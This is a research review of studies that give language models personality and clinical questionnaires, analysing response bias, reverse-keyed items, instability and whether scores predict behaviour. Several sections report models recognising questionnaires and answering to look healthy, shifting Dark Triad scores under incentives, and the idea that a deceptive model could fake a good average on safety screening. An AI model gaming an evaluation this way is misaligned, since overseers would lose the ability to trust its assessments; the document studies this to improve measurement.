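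GPT-4's score on the submissiveness facet deserved more attention than it got. The model scored 2.0, compared with a human average of 1.17 and no more than 1.25 for the other three models. That could be a sign of sycophancy, but the facet has only four statements, so a couple of different answers would have changed the score considerably.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this work on newer models, or to have given models in their default state an ICD-11 trait scale or a HiTOP measure. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) comes closest, but it gave the Personality Inventory for ICD-11 to human patients and used the language models as diagnosticians. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, lists the Big Five, the Dark Triad and the six-trait HEXACO model as the prominent frameworks. The rest of the evidence therefore comes from Dark Triad scales and from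 older clinical tests that mix traits with symptoms.

### Dark Triad and MMPI-2 scores from 2022 and 2023

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, gave the SD3 to several early models, and a later version of the paper covers five. They presented each of the 27 statements with its five options in all 120 possible orders, because a model's answer can depend on the order. They collected three answers per order, or 360 per statement. For comparison, they averaged the results of ten studies with 7,863 human participants.

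| Model | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 |
| People | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 |

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that all the models scored above the human average, but GPT-4 did not score above it on psychopathy, and GPT-3.5 barely did. Psychopathy scores fell with each successive GPT model, while Machiavellianism and narcissism scores stayed above average. The differences are not dramatic. GPT-4's narcissism score, for example, was 0.40 above the human mean, about two thirds of the human standard deviation that Li and colleagues report.

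GPT-3, which had no training as an assistant, scored close to 3, the midpoint of the scale, on every trait measured. Random answers would give much the same result. Since people average 2.09 on psychopathy, a model that answered at random would score as more psychopathic than the average person.

The same models appeared agreeable on a Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4 scored 4.44 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with an American average of 3.78. Antagonism is supposed to be extremely low agreeableness, so a model should not score high on both agreeableness and an antagonistic trait like Machiavellianism. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a dark personality can still give the proper answers on the Big Five because its statements use more positive language. But the SD3 could equally be the misleading questionnaire. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*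 (2026) still presents SD3 scores from GPT models as a sign of "latent dark traits", a stronger claim than these figures support.

In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), the psychologist Ann Speed got a different result. GPT-3.5 scored below the human norm on Machiavellianism, at or below it on psychopathy, and above it only on narcissism. The instructions may explain the difference. GPT-3.5 kept responding that it was an AI, so Speed asked it to pretend it wasn't. When Speed asked what it was doing, it responded a couple of times that it had created a persona from positive human traits. If that is right, Speed tested a persona that the instructions induced rather than the default one.

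Speed also gave GPT-3.5 the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2 (MMPI-2), a test of 567 true-or-false statements that clinicians use to assess mental disorder. Results are reported as T-scores, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. GPT-3.5 scored 96 on the schizophrenia scale, 85 on hypomania, 83 on paranoia and 81 on psychasthenia (roughly, anxiety and obsessive doubt). In a person, these scores would suggest a severe disorder.

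GPT-3.5's MMPI-2 scores should not count for much here. The MMPI-2 has validity scales that detect careless or dishonest answers, including one that detects people who answer "true" to everything. Speed says that a score above 80 on that scale makes the profile invalid. GPT-3.5 scored 120, having answered "true" to 77% of the statements. Speed interpreted the profile anyway because another validity scale suggested that the answers weren't random, but that doesn't rule out a tendency to agree with most statements.

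Speed completed this test only once, and it took more than three hours. At statement 489, which concerned alcohol and drugs, the model refused to go on pretending, so Speed skipped the statement and finished in a new conversation. A second attempt six weeks later ended at statement 190, when the model again refused.

### Twenty-two newer models

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova et al., November 2026) reports much broader results, from 22 models and 11 questionnaires in Russian. The questionnaires included the SD3, a hostility inventory and several scales for depression and anxiety. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, several from DeepSeek, and two Russian ones, GigaChat and Alice. Each model received a whole questionnaire at once, three times at each available temperature setting.

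High neuroticism was the most common result. Most models also had raised scores for suspicion, negativism and indirect hostility. Their other scores varied. Qwen3 had the highest scores for aggression and Machiavellianism, and GigaChat and DeepSeek-V4 also had pronounced dark traits. GigaChat scored highest for depression. An OpenAI model that the paper calls both GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6-Luna had no depressive symptoms and fairly low scores on most of the dark traits.

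Fedorinina and colleagues rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 100, using the formula (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100. This puts different questionnaires on one chart, but because they did not use population norms, a "high" score is not necessarily one that would be unusual in a person. Their only human comparison is a pilot in which 15 volunteers answered the questionnaires themselves and then had their usual chatbot answer them. The chatbots scored lower than their users on anxiety and depression, but higher on several aggression and hostility scales.

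In the pilot, the chatbots' scores also correlated with their users' (r = 0.63), which Fedorinina and colleagues take as a sign that models partly adapt to the people they talk to. The correlation doesn't establish that, because they calculated it across 40 scales, and people in general tend to score higher on some scales than on others. A chatbot's scores would probably correlate with a stranger's too. A proper test would have compared each chatbot's scores with its own user's and with those of the other 14 users.

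Scores on the personality questionnaires changed little across repeated runs, but depression and anxiety scores changed much more. Fedorinina and colleagues point out that people's symptoms also fluctuate more than their traits. But they measured variation by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, which makes small changes look large when the mean is near zero, as it was for some of the symptom scales. Some scales with higher means also varied a lot, so this explains only part of the difference.

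The main difficulty is the prompt, which began "You are a human taking a psychological questionnaire". Fedorinina and colleagues chose it because it produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. That was a sensible practical choice, but the models may have been describing an imagined person as a result. When asked to explain their answers, many models described simulating an average, balanced human being. o4-mini's explanation was that it had no real self and so "resorted to a universal solution — always '1'". Fedorinina and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answers.

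*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) moved further from the default persona by treating ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients before testing them. Claude refused the client role. The results are useful mainly for showing how much the format matters. On a seven-question anxiety scale from 0 to 21, ChatGPT in its extended-thinking mode scored 12 when it received one question at a time and 0 when it received all seven together. When given the full questionnaire at once, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised the test and gave the healthiest possible answers. Gemini 3.0 Pro did not, and scored 15 and 19.

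### MindShift

In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave each model a short description of an ordinary person, such as a vegetarian who likes swimming and works in advertising, rather than asking the model directly about itself. The model then completed a sentence recording whether that person had marked an MMPI-2 statement true or false. They repeated this for 100 such people and scored 15 scales, of which antisocial practices, anger and cynicism are closest to antagonism.

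Vasiliuk and colleagues' T-scores have a different meaning from Speed's. A T-score is calculated as T = 50 + 10 × (x − μ) / σ, where x is the raw score. In clinical use, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for people. Vasiliuk and colleagues instead calculated them from the answers of 41 language models, which gave many of those answers while playing anxious, angry or antisocial characters. A score of 50 is therefore the average for that mix of answers, and a score below 50 doesn't mean that a model is healthier than a person.

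The scores can still be compared with one another. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, usually lowered them. On antisocial practices, the raw version of Gemma-2 9B scored 62 and the tuned version 37. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 63 to 48. Falcon 7B's rose from 51 to 64, but its tuned version had answered "true" 96% of the time. Vasiliuk and colleagues declared that profile invalid but still interpreted it. The raw Gemma and Qwen models have profiles of a similar shape, with high scores on nearly every problem scale and low scores on the two validity scales that mostly count "false" answers. Tuning may have made these models less antisocial, or only less inclined to answer "true".

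Vasiliuk and colleagues then added several sentences of pathology to each description to test whether the scores would change accordingly. In large tuned models from the Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families, a strong description moved the score in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time. They conclude that the test is valid for language models. However, the descriptions closely resemble the content of the scales. The antisocial one mentions stealing, bullying at school and contempt for the law, so a model could answer accordingly just by understanding the text. The result does show that a questionnaire can detect a persona spelled out in the prompt.

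### Where the results agree and conflict

Assistant training seems to move scores in a socially desirable direction. The MindShift results and the falling psychopathy scores in the GPT series fit this pattern, and *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero et al., 2026) found such a shift on Big Five tests across 244 models. In the Russian study, 18 of the 22 models had raised scores on a scale meant to detect people who present themselves too favourably. Models also score low on callousness fairly consistently. Three of Hamalwa's four models were below the human average on that facet, and GPT-4 was below average on the SD3's psychopathy scale.

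Studies disagree about Machiavellianism. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored above average, while Speed found that it scored below. It is also unclear how much models differ from one another. Zierahn and colleagues found little difference on the Big Five, whereas Hamalwa found a large one between two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even the same model's scores may change from one month to the next, judging by the title of *Personality testing of large language models* (2024), which reports "limited temporal stability".

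The anxiety results are the most puzzling. In Hamalwa's PID-5 results, GPT-4 scored 2.56 out of 3 for anxiousness, about two standard deviations above the average person. On the Big Five questionnaire that Li and colleagues used, it scored 2.32 out of 5 for neuroticism, below the American average of 2.90. The two traits overlap heavily, so a person would be very unlikely to get both results.

A possible explanation comes from *If LLMs are all persona, whose persona are they?*, a project shared on Hacker News in 2026 and a weaker source than the papers. According to its summary, 31 models from seven companies all scored low on the Dark Triad. When the models answered as a typical human instead of as themselves, their neuroticism scores rose by 1.69 points on a five-point scale. If that holds up, the high neuroticism in the Russian study may mostly reflect how language models portray people.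 Giving one model the PID-5 under both instructions would show whether its clinical trait scores change in the same way.

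## Do the scores measure traits or answering habits?

A model can get a high anxiousness score because its answers describe an anxious character, or because it tends to pick high numbers whatever the statement is about. Psychologists call such a tendency a response bias. In Speed's MMPI-2 results, an extreme case, GPT-3.5 answered "true" to 77% of the statements. The largest study of the problem attributes most of the differences between models' scores to bias. Its evidence is strong for small models and weaker for large ones, and it did not test deliberately induced personas.

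### How reverse-keyed items expose a bias

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 56 models on 29 scales and tasks. Ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. The other 46 were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Five of the instruments were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-statement questionnaire. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk, some through statements and some through behaviour, such as choosing between lotteries. The study didn't use the PID-5 or a Dark Triad scale, but a few of its instruments measured impulsivity, a facet of disinhibition.

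Meyer and colleagues put each statement in a new conversation, so a model could not see its earlier answers. They then described every answer with one equation:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response bias, and ε is random noise. The sign k is +1 for an ordinary (forward-keyed) statement and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, where agreement indicates less of the trait.

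For example, a fairly neurotic respondent (θ = 4) on a five-point scale with midpoint m = 3 might answer every item half a point too high (b = 0.5). Without noise, their answer to "I worry about things" would be 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, and their answer to the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool" would be 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The trait raises the first answer and lowers the second, while the bias raises both.

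The same thing happens across a group of respondents. A respondent's forward-keyed answers average θ + b and the reverse-keyed ones average 2m − θ + b. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and the two are negatively correlated. If they differ mainly in bias, the same respondents are high on both and the correlation is positive. Provided trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two averages is

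σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² is the variance of the bias between respondents and σ_θ² is the variance of the trait. A positive value means that bias varies more than the trait does.

On the Big Five scales, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the 56 models. Meyer and colleagues convert a correlation ρ into the share of variance due to bias with the formula (1 + ρ) / 2. For neuroticism, that gives (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% in people and (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% in models. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% between models.

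Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 statements. Removing them lowered the correlations, but all stayed at +0.55 or higher. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Sycophancy does not explain this bias well, because it should make models agree too much. Meyer and colleagues do not know what causes it.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't show how large the bias is in any one model. If every model had the same trait level, bias would explain all of the systematic variation even if each model's bias were tiny. Developers train their assistants towards similar characters, and Zierahn and colleagues found that models differ little on the Big Five, so part of the 81–90% may reflect models being alike. But this similarity can't explain all of it, because the models' estimated trait levels clustered near the midpoint on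 every scale. Models that consistently described a kind, calm assistant should be well above the midpoint on agreeableness and well below it on neuroticism.

The panel also consisted mostly of small models, with a median of 7.5 billion parameters. Among the open-weight models, bias fell slightly with size, but not significantly. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. Their correlations were weaker but still positive, and ten models are too few to conclude much more.

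### Why consistent answers are weak evidence

Psychologists often judge a scale by Cronbach's alpha, a statistic based on how strongly responses to its statements correlate. A value near 1 means that respondents who score high on one statement tend to score high on the rest. Researchers usually take this as a sign that the scale measures something real.

In a biased respondent, statements also go together because the bias affects all of them. Let p be the share of reverse-keyed statements. It follows from the response equation that, after reverse scoring, the average covariance between two statements on a long scale is roughly

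σ_θ² + σ_b²(1 − 2p)²

Bias adds as much to the apparent consistency as the trait does when no statements are reverse-keyed (p = 0), and adds nothing when half of them are (p = 0.5).

The models' results followed this pattern. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would look excellent in a study of people. On balanced instruments, consistency fell to about zero, and alpha dropped as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with consistency at r = −0.95. In people the correlation was −0.41, and their answers remained consistent on balanced scales.

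Meyer and colleagues varied whether a model saw earlier questions, how they extracted its answer, and the order of the options, but the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions. Misreadings of words like "not" don't explain the correlation either, because the Big Five result hardly changed without the reverse-keyed statements that contained a negation.

Answering habits also affected behavioural tasks. A risk-seeking model should choose the risky lottery whether it is labelled A or B, but many models tended to choose one label. A tester who replaces questionnaires with choices therefore still needs to balance the position of the options.

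### What this would do to a PID-5 score

Nobody has run this analysis on the PID-5. The inference below applies Meyer and colleagues' equation to the questionnaire's scoring key, and it assumes that models answer clinical statements the same way they answer Big Five statements.

Reverse scoring turns an answer x into 2m − x. A forward-keyed statement then contributes θ + b on average, and a reverse-keyed one contributes θ − b. If a share p of the statements is reverse-keyed, the expected score is

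(1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + b(1 − 2p)

The official key, whose list of reversed items Hamalwa reproduces, reverses 16 of the 220 statements, so p is about 0.073. Suppose a model's true level is 0.5 on the 0–3 scale and its bias is 0.4. Its average over the whole questionnaire would be 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.855, or about 0.84, whereas a balanced questionnaire would give 0.5.

The antagonism score has even less protection against answering habits than the questionnaire as a whole. According to the American Psychiatric Association's key, only one of the 21 statements behind the domain score is reverse-keyed. It belongs to deceitfulness, so manipulativeness and grandiosity have none. Callousness, which is outside the domain score, has one reverse-keyed statement out of 14. Six of the questionnaire's 16 reverse-keyed statements are in a single facet, risk taking. The table shows expected scores for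 three imaginary models.

| Facet or domain | Reverse-keyed statements | True level 0.5, bias 0.4 | Answers 2 to everything | Answers 0 to everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulativeness | 0 of 5 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Deceitfulness | 1 of 10 | 0.82 | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| Grandiosity | 0 of 6 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Antagonism (mean of the three above) | 1 of 21 | 0.87 | 1.97 | 0.10 |
| Callousness | 1 of 14 | 0.84 | 1.93 | 0.21 |
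| Risk taking | 6 of 14 | 0.56 | 1.57 | 1.29 |

The model in the third column has the same true level on every trait, but it appears much more manipulative than risk-taking. In the last column, a model that denies everything looks almost free of antagonism. The second error is more worrying for safety work, because a developer would probably investigate a model that scored 1.97 and might well approve one that scored 0.10.

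The equation is only approximate near the ends of the scale. With a true level of 0.5 and a bias of 0.4, the expected answer to a reverse-keyed statement is 2.9, and a bias above 0.5 would put it over the maximum of 3.

Hamalwa's published scores allow a rough check. GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 scored 0.30 for deceitfulness and 0.21 for callousness, exactly what a model would score by answering 0 to every statement in those facets, including the reverse-keyed ones. Other sets of answers give the same totals, so the match only suggests that the model answered this way. GPT-4 scored 0.10 and 0.07, which is possible only if it agreed with the reverse-keyed statements, so on those two facets at least, its answers followed the content.

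ChatGPT's answers varied with the statement, even though many of its scores were exactly 2.0. If it had answered 2 almost regardless of the statement, its callousness score would have been about 1.93, but it was 1.00.

Within one model's profile, bias shifts facet scores by similar amounts if the facets have a similar share of reverse-keyed statements. GPT-4's anxiousness score (2.56, with one reversed statement in nine) was about two and a half points above its callousness score. A uniform habit of picking high or low numbers cannot produce that gap. Bias is therefore a bigger problem for comparing a model with other models or human norms than for identifying its own highest traits.

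The SD3, which supplies most of the evidence on dark personas, is also unevenly keyed. Jones and Paulhus's key reverses three of the nine narcissism statements, two of the nine psychopathy statements and none of the Machiavellianism statements. A model that answered 4 to every statement would score 4.0 for Machiavellianism, 3.6 for psychopathy and 3.3 for narcissism. This may be one reason studies disagree about whether GPT-3.5 is Machiavellian.

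The obvious fix is to write more reverse-keyed statements, though the new questionnaire would need fresh human norms. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier fix, reversing the response scale for half of the items so that 0 means "very true" for those, but nobody has tested it. Another possibility is to estimate the bias from risk taking, the one PID-5 facet that is nearly balanced, and subtract it from the other facets' scores. If a model averaged 1.4 on the eight forward-keyed risk statements and 2.4 on the six reversed ones, before flipping, its estimated bias would be (1.4 + 2.4) / 2 − 1.5 = 0.4. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is fairly stable within one questionnaire, which supports this approach, but 14 statements would give only a rough estimate.

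### Reordering and rewording the questions

A biased model may still be perfectly consistent, for example if it always answers 2. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues looked for the opposite problem, where a model's answers change with incidental details of how the questions are presented. They gave the SD3 and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to 25 open models, the largest with 685 billion parameters. In their test, PERSIST, models answer the same 71 questions in 250 random orders, one at a time, with the earlier questions and answers left in the conversation. In the main experiments they set the temperature to 0 so that differences between runs would come from the order rather than random sampling.

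The order affected the answers. Answers to a given question varied less in larger models, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. That seems too strong, because a model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 3 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging nine such answers into a trait score would reduce the variation further, unless a particular order pushed them all the same way. For the largest models, this variation is a reason to repeat the test and report the spread. It is a much more serious problem for small models, some of which varied by about a point.

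They also reworded each question in 100 ways. For the four models above 50 billion parameters in this comparison, rewording changed the answers more than reordering did. This complicates balancing the PID-5 by rewriting its statements, because some of the change in a score would come from the new wording alone.

Models that reasoned step by step before answering varied more from run to run, although most became more certain of each answer. Tosato and colleagues think the answers vary because a model writes a different justification each time, which leads to a different answer. A single confident answer with a sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence of a stable persona.

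The instability of the scores does not seem to come from statements that make no sense for a chatbot. Tosato and colleagues replaced such statements, for example turning one about lying to get one's way into "Truth is secondary to reaching a goal." The adapted questionnaires were about as unstable as the originals.

PERSIST also contains some evidence that bias doesn't explain everything. As models got larger, their scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness rose while those for all three Dark Triad traits fell. A habit of picking high numbers would tend to raise both groups of scores, so the larger models must have been responding to what the statements meant. The larger models' scores were more extreme than people's usually are, which may also explain some of the added consistency, because answers near the end of a scale have little room to vary.

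Tosato and colleagues propose that inconsistency could be a warning sign of a misaligned persona, since faking a good average might be easier for a deceptive model than staying consistent over hundreds of reordered tests. They prompted models with antisocial and schizophrenia profiles based on DSM-5 criteria. Both profiles raised the scores for undesirable traits, but the researchers report a significant increase in variability only for the schizophrenia profile. A check for inconsistency would therefore miss an antisocial persona that answers steadily, and developers should arguably worry more about that persona.

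### Recognising the test and playing to it

Reverse-keyed statements don't protect against a respondent who understands the questions and chooses answers to make an impression. A job applicant who wants to seem calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", as a calm person would. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, this changes θ but not b, so even a perfectly balanced PID-5 would record the impression as a trait.

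ChatGPT and Grok seem to have done something similar when they recognised whole questionnaires in the therapy-style study by Khadangi and colleagues. On the Penn State Worry Questionnaire, which runs from 16 to 80, ChatGPT in its extended-thinking mode scored 80 when it received one question at a time and 16 when it received them all together. Five of the 16 statements are reverse-keyed, so answering 1 throughout would give 36 and answering 5 throughout would give 60. To reach the two extremes, ChatGPT must have been tracking the meaning of the statements both times and describing opposite characters.

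Its score on an empathy questionnaire also rose, from 35 to 61 out of 80, as expected of a respondent trying to look good. But ChatGPT's instant mode looked healthy on the worry questionnaire in both formats, and Khadangi and colleagues do not report how often the models named a test. Seeing all the questions together might also change the answers in other ways, such as by making them easier to keep consistent.

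In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of incentives directly. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, about 1,000 short scenarios for each Dark Triad trait. The scenarios come from TRAIT, a benchmark built by expanding Big Five and Dark Triad questionnaire items, so the results are not SD3 scores. Each scenario has four possible responses in random order, two that express the trait and two that don't, and the score is the percentage of trait-expressing choices. Because the order is random, a preference for one position cannot raise the score much.

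In the baseline condition, Popa and colleagues told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In the other conditions they described a situation without saying how to answer:

- The model was applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre.
- A court was deciding whether the model was ready to return to society.
- The model was applying to lead a restructuring that would harm employees.
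- After a serious legal incident, a court was choosing between punishment and clinical treatment.

The treatment-centre job lowered most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism. The court's decision about release also lowered them, but less consistently. The restructuring job raised both scores in most models, and the choice between punishment and treatment had mixed effects. Psychopathy scores moved less predictably, partly because many were already close to zero and could not fall much further. A few sentences of context were enough to change a Dark Triad profile, even though nobody had told the models to look good or bad.

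Popa and colleagues then made the demand explicit by telling models applying for the restructuring job to project a "ruthless strategic profile". Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. The increases were smaller in the legal version, which told models to simulate severe impairment. In that version, 37% to 61% of GPT-4.1's responses were also missing, depending on the trait, because the model didn't answer or a filter blocked its answers.

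Faking is a doubtful name for the explicit job condition. In people, faking means hiding one's own character behind another. A model told to seem ruthless may instead be adopting a ruthless persona as instructed. Its answers would be the same either way, so the experiment does not show that any model was concealing its real traits. The results do show that a low Dark Triad score describes a model in a particular context. A test openly presented as a safety check could therefore produce a more flattering score than the same model would get elsewhere.

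### The case for the questionnaires

The best evidence for questionnaires comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, later revised and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They tested 18 models on the 300-item Big Five questionnaire that Meyer and colleagues used, a 44-item one, and 11 tests of related traits. They concluded that larger instruction-tuned models can produce reliable and valid scores under suitable prompts.

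Each model answered prompts as 1,250 simulated respondents, so that the answers would vary enough for the statistics. Each respondent combined one of 50 short biographies, which included details such as a peanut allergy or a liking for home renovation, with one of five ways of introducing a statement and one of five ways of presenting the answer options.

Scores were much more reliable with instruction tuning. Reliability figures for Google's instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 62B averaged in the mid to high 0.90s, while alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for PaLM 62B, the same-sized model without instruction tuning. Reliability also improved from acceptable in the smallest Flan-PaLM and Llama 2-Chat models to excellent in the largest.

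Response bias cannot easily explain those high consistency figures. On each of the questionnaire's scales, the proportion of reverse-keyed statements, p, is between 40% and 60%, so (1 − 2p)² is at most 0.04 and bias can add almost nothing to the consistency. On a test this balanced, high consistency has to come from answers that follow the meaning of the statements.

Serapio-García and colleagues also checked construct validity, or whether a score reflects the trait it is named after. Scores for the same trait on the two Big Five questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average in GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM, and at about zero in the raw Llama 2 models. Distinguishing one trait from another (discriminant validity) was harder. To pass, same-trait correlations had to exceed different-trait ones by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o passed at 0.48, but GPT-4o mini (0.38) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.28)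 did not. A model can therefore give very consistent answers and still partly blur different traits, perhaps because it portrays some simulated people as generally nice and others as generally unpleasant. For clinical traits, this would make it difficult to tell whether a persona was antagonistic, disinhibited or just generally bad.

All of these checks compare answers with other answers. Serapio-García warned in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks.

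The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Serapio-García and colleagues compared 1,250 simulated people within one model, while Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models in their default state. A large model can portray different people consistently even if its default score is weak evidence of how it differs from other models. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study personas induced by prompting or steering.

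Induced personas may in fact be easier to measure than default ones, because a researcher can compare a model with itself. If θ and b change by Δθ and Δb, the expected score changes by

Δθ + Δb(1 − 2p)

When the bias stays the same, Δb is zero and the change in the score equals the change in the trait, even on a badly unbalanced questionnaire. For example, if a model's manipulativeness score rises from 0.9 to 2.1 after fine-tuning and its bias is constant, the trait has risen by 1.2 regardless of the size of the bias, as long as the model's answers are not stuck at the end of the scale.

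But fine-tuning can also alter the bias. If it only made the model more likely to agree, raising b by 0.6, the manipulativeness score would rise by 0.6 with no change in the trait. Risk taking would rise by less than 0.1, because the effects on its forward-keyed and reversed statements nearly cancel out. If every PID-5 facet except risk taking has gone up, a researcher should therefore suspect the model's answering habits before concluding that its persona has become pathological.

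## Do a model's reported traits predict what it does?

Even a questionnaire free of response bias would be little use for safety if its scores were unrelated to conduct. Psychologists say a score has predictive validity when it forecasts something outside the test, such as how a person behaves at work. A developer who screens models for antagonism before giving one access to customers' accounts needs predictive validity above all, because the screening gives false reassurance if low-scoring models cheat customers as often as high-scoring ones.

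Even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and one specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, which is about 4% of the variation, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). Yet *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites evidence that Big Five scores predict divorce, career success and even mortality. These outcomes reflect many acts over many years, whereas a single act depends mostly on the situation, so one behavioural task is a harsh test of any trait score.

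### Questionnaires against behavioural tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first compared the traits reported by six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, using a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire. The tuned models reported more openness and agreeableness and less neuroticism. Their answers also suggested stable personalities. They varied 40% less from run to run on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation, and the reported traits correlated with one another much as they do in people.

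The researchers then gave 12 tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four tasks adapted from psychology:

- For risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some cards won points and others lost them.
- For social bias, it matched words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice, which showed whether its confidence matched its accuracy and whether the two ratings matched each other.
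- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after a user had given the opposite opinion.

Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction found in humans, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores therefore had some relation to behavior, but no one could have predicted whether a high score meant better or worse behavior. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, with 82% of its associations in the human direction.

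Each model's 27 runs differed only in temperature, system prompt and random seed, so the analysis of a single model tests whether small changes in its score go with small changes in its behaviour. Such a link would be hard to detect, as it would be in a person who took the same test 27 times in a week.

Comparisons between models avoid that problem, and they also suggest that questionnaires predict behaviour poorly. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into matching scenarios and ran both on 25 models. The models' ranking by self-report often did not match their ranking by behaviour. The use of trait words borrowed from humans can't be the whole explanation, because *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also found a gap between self-report and behaviour, using a questionnaire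 built from the ways models differ in their behaviour.

Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the *Personality Illusion* team, suspected that the Big Five was too broad. They tested 11 models on similar tasks and added questions about the specific behaviour being tested, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in an upcoming card game. The Big Five again predicted behaviour no better than chance. Three of its 88 correlations were significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and only one of the three had the expected sign.

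The specific questions predicted the model's behaviour much better, at least when the model answered them in the same conversation as the task. The last column below shows how well a model's behaviour in one conversation matched its behaviour in another under the same settings.

| Task | Correlation with self-report, same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
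| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking (cards) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the questionnaire seems to have worked as an instruction. Models acted on their answers about deferring to others while those answers were still in the conversation, but the link between answers and behavior disappeared in a new conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link across separate conversations.

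The last column also limits what any questionnaire could achieve. In classical test theory, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed

r_max = √(r_xx × r_yy)

where r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures. For honesty, self-reports had a consistency of 0.81 and behaviour 0.45, so the ceiling is about 0.60, and the observed 0.53 comes close to it. For sycophancy the ceiling is zero, because the behaviour itself did not repeat. These ceilings are rough, since the consistency figures compare conversations with and without the questionnaire in view, and Kocielnik and colleagues call the honesty result provisional. Still, a failed prediction can mean that the model has no stable tendency to predict, rather than that it described itself wrongly.

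The implicit bias result is more troubling because models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers, and their behaviour was almost perfectly stable. A developer who relied on the questionnaire to choose a less biased model would have chosen the wrong one.

The AMPD's domains are as broad as the Big Five, so there is little reason to expect PID-5 domain scores to predict behavior better. A narrow facet such as deceitfulness might, because it is closer to particular acts. Nobody appears to have tested this.

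### When a prompt assigns the trait

Han and colleagues also tried persona induction, which they call persona injection. They prompted models to be agreeable and measured sycophancy, then prompted them to be self-regulated and measured risk-taking. They used regressions to test how well each score predicted whether a model had received the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received the agreeable persona by about 52 (β = 3.95, and e^3.95 ≈ 52). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (β = 0.03). The result depended somewhat on the persona's wording, and at least one of three wordings had a small but significant effect on sycophancy. No wording of the self-regulated persona had a significant effect on risk-taking.

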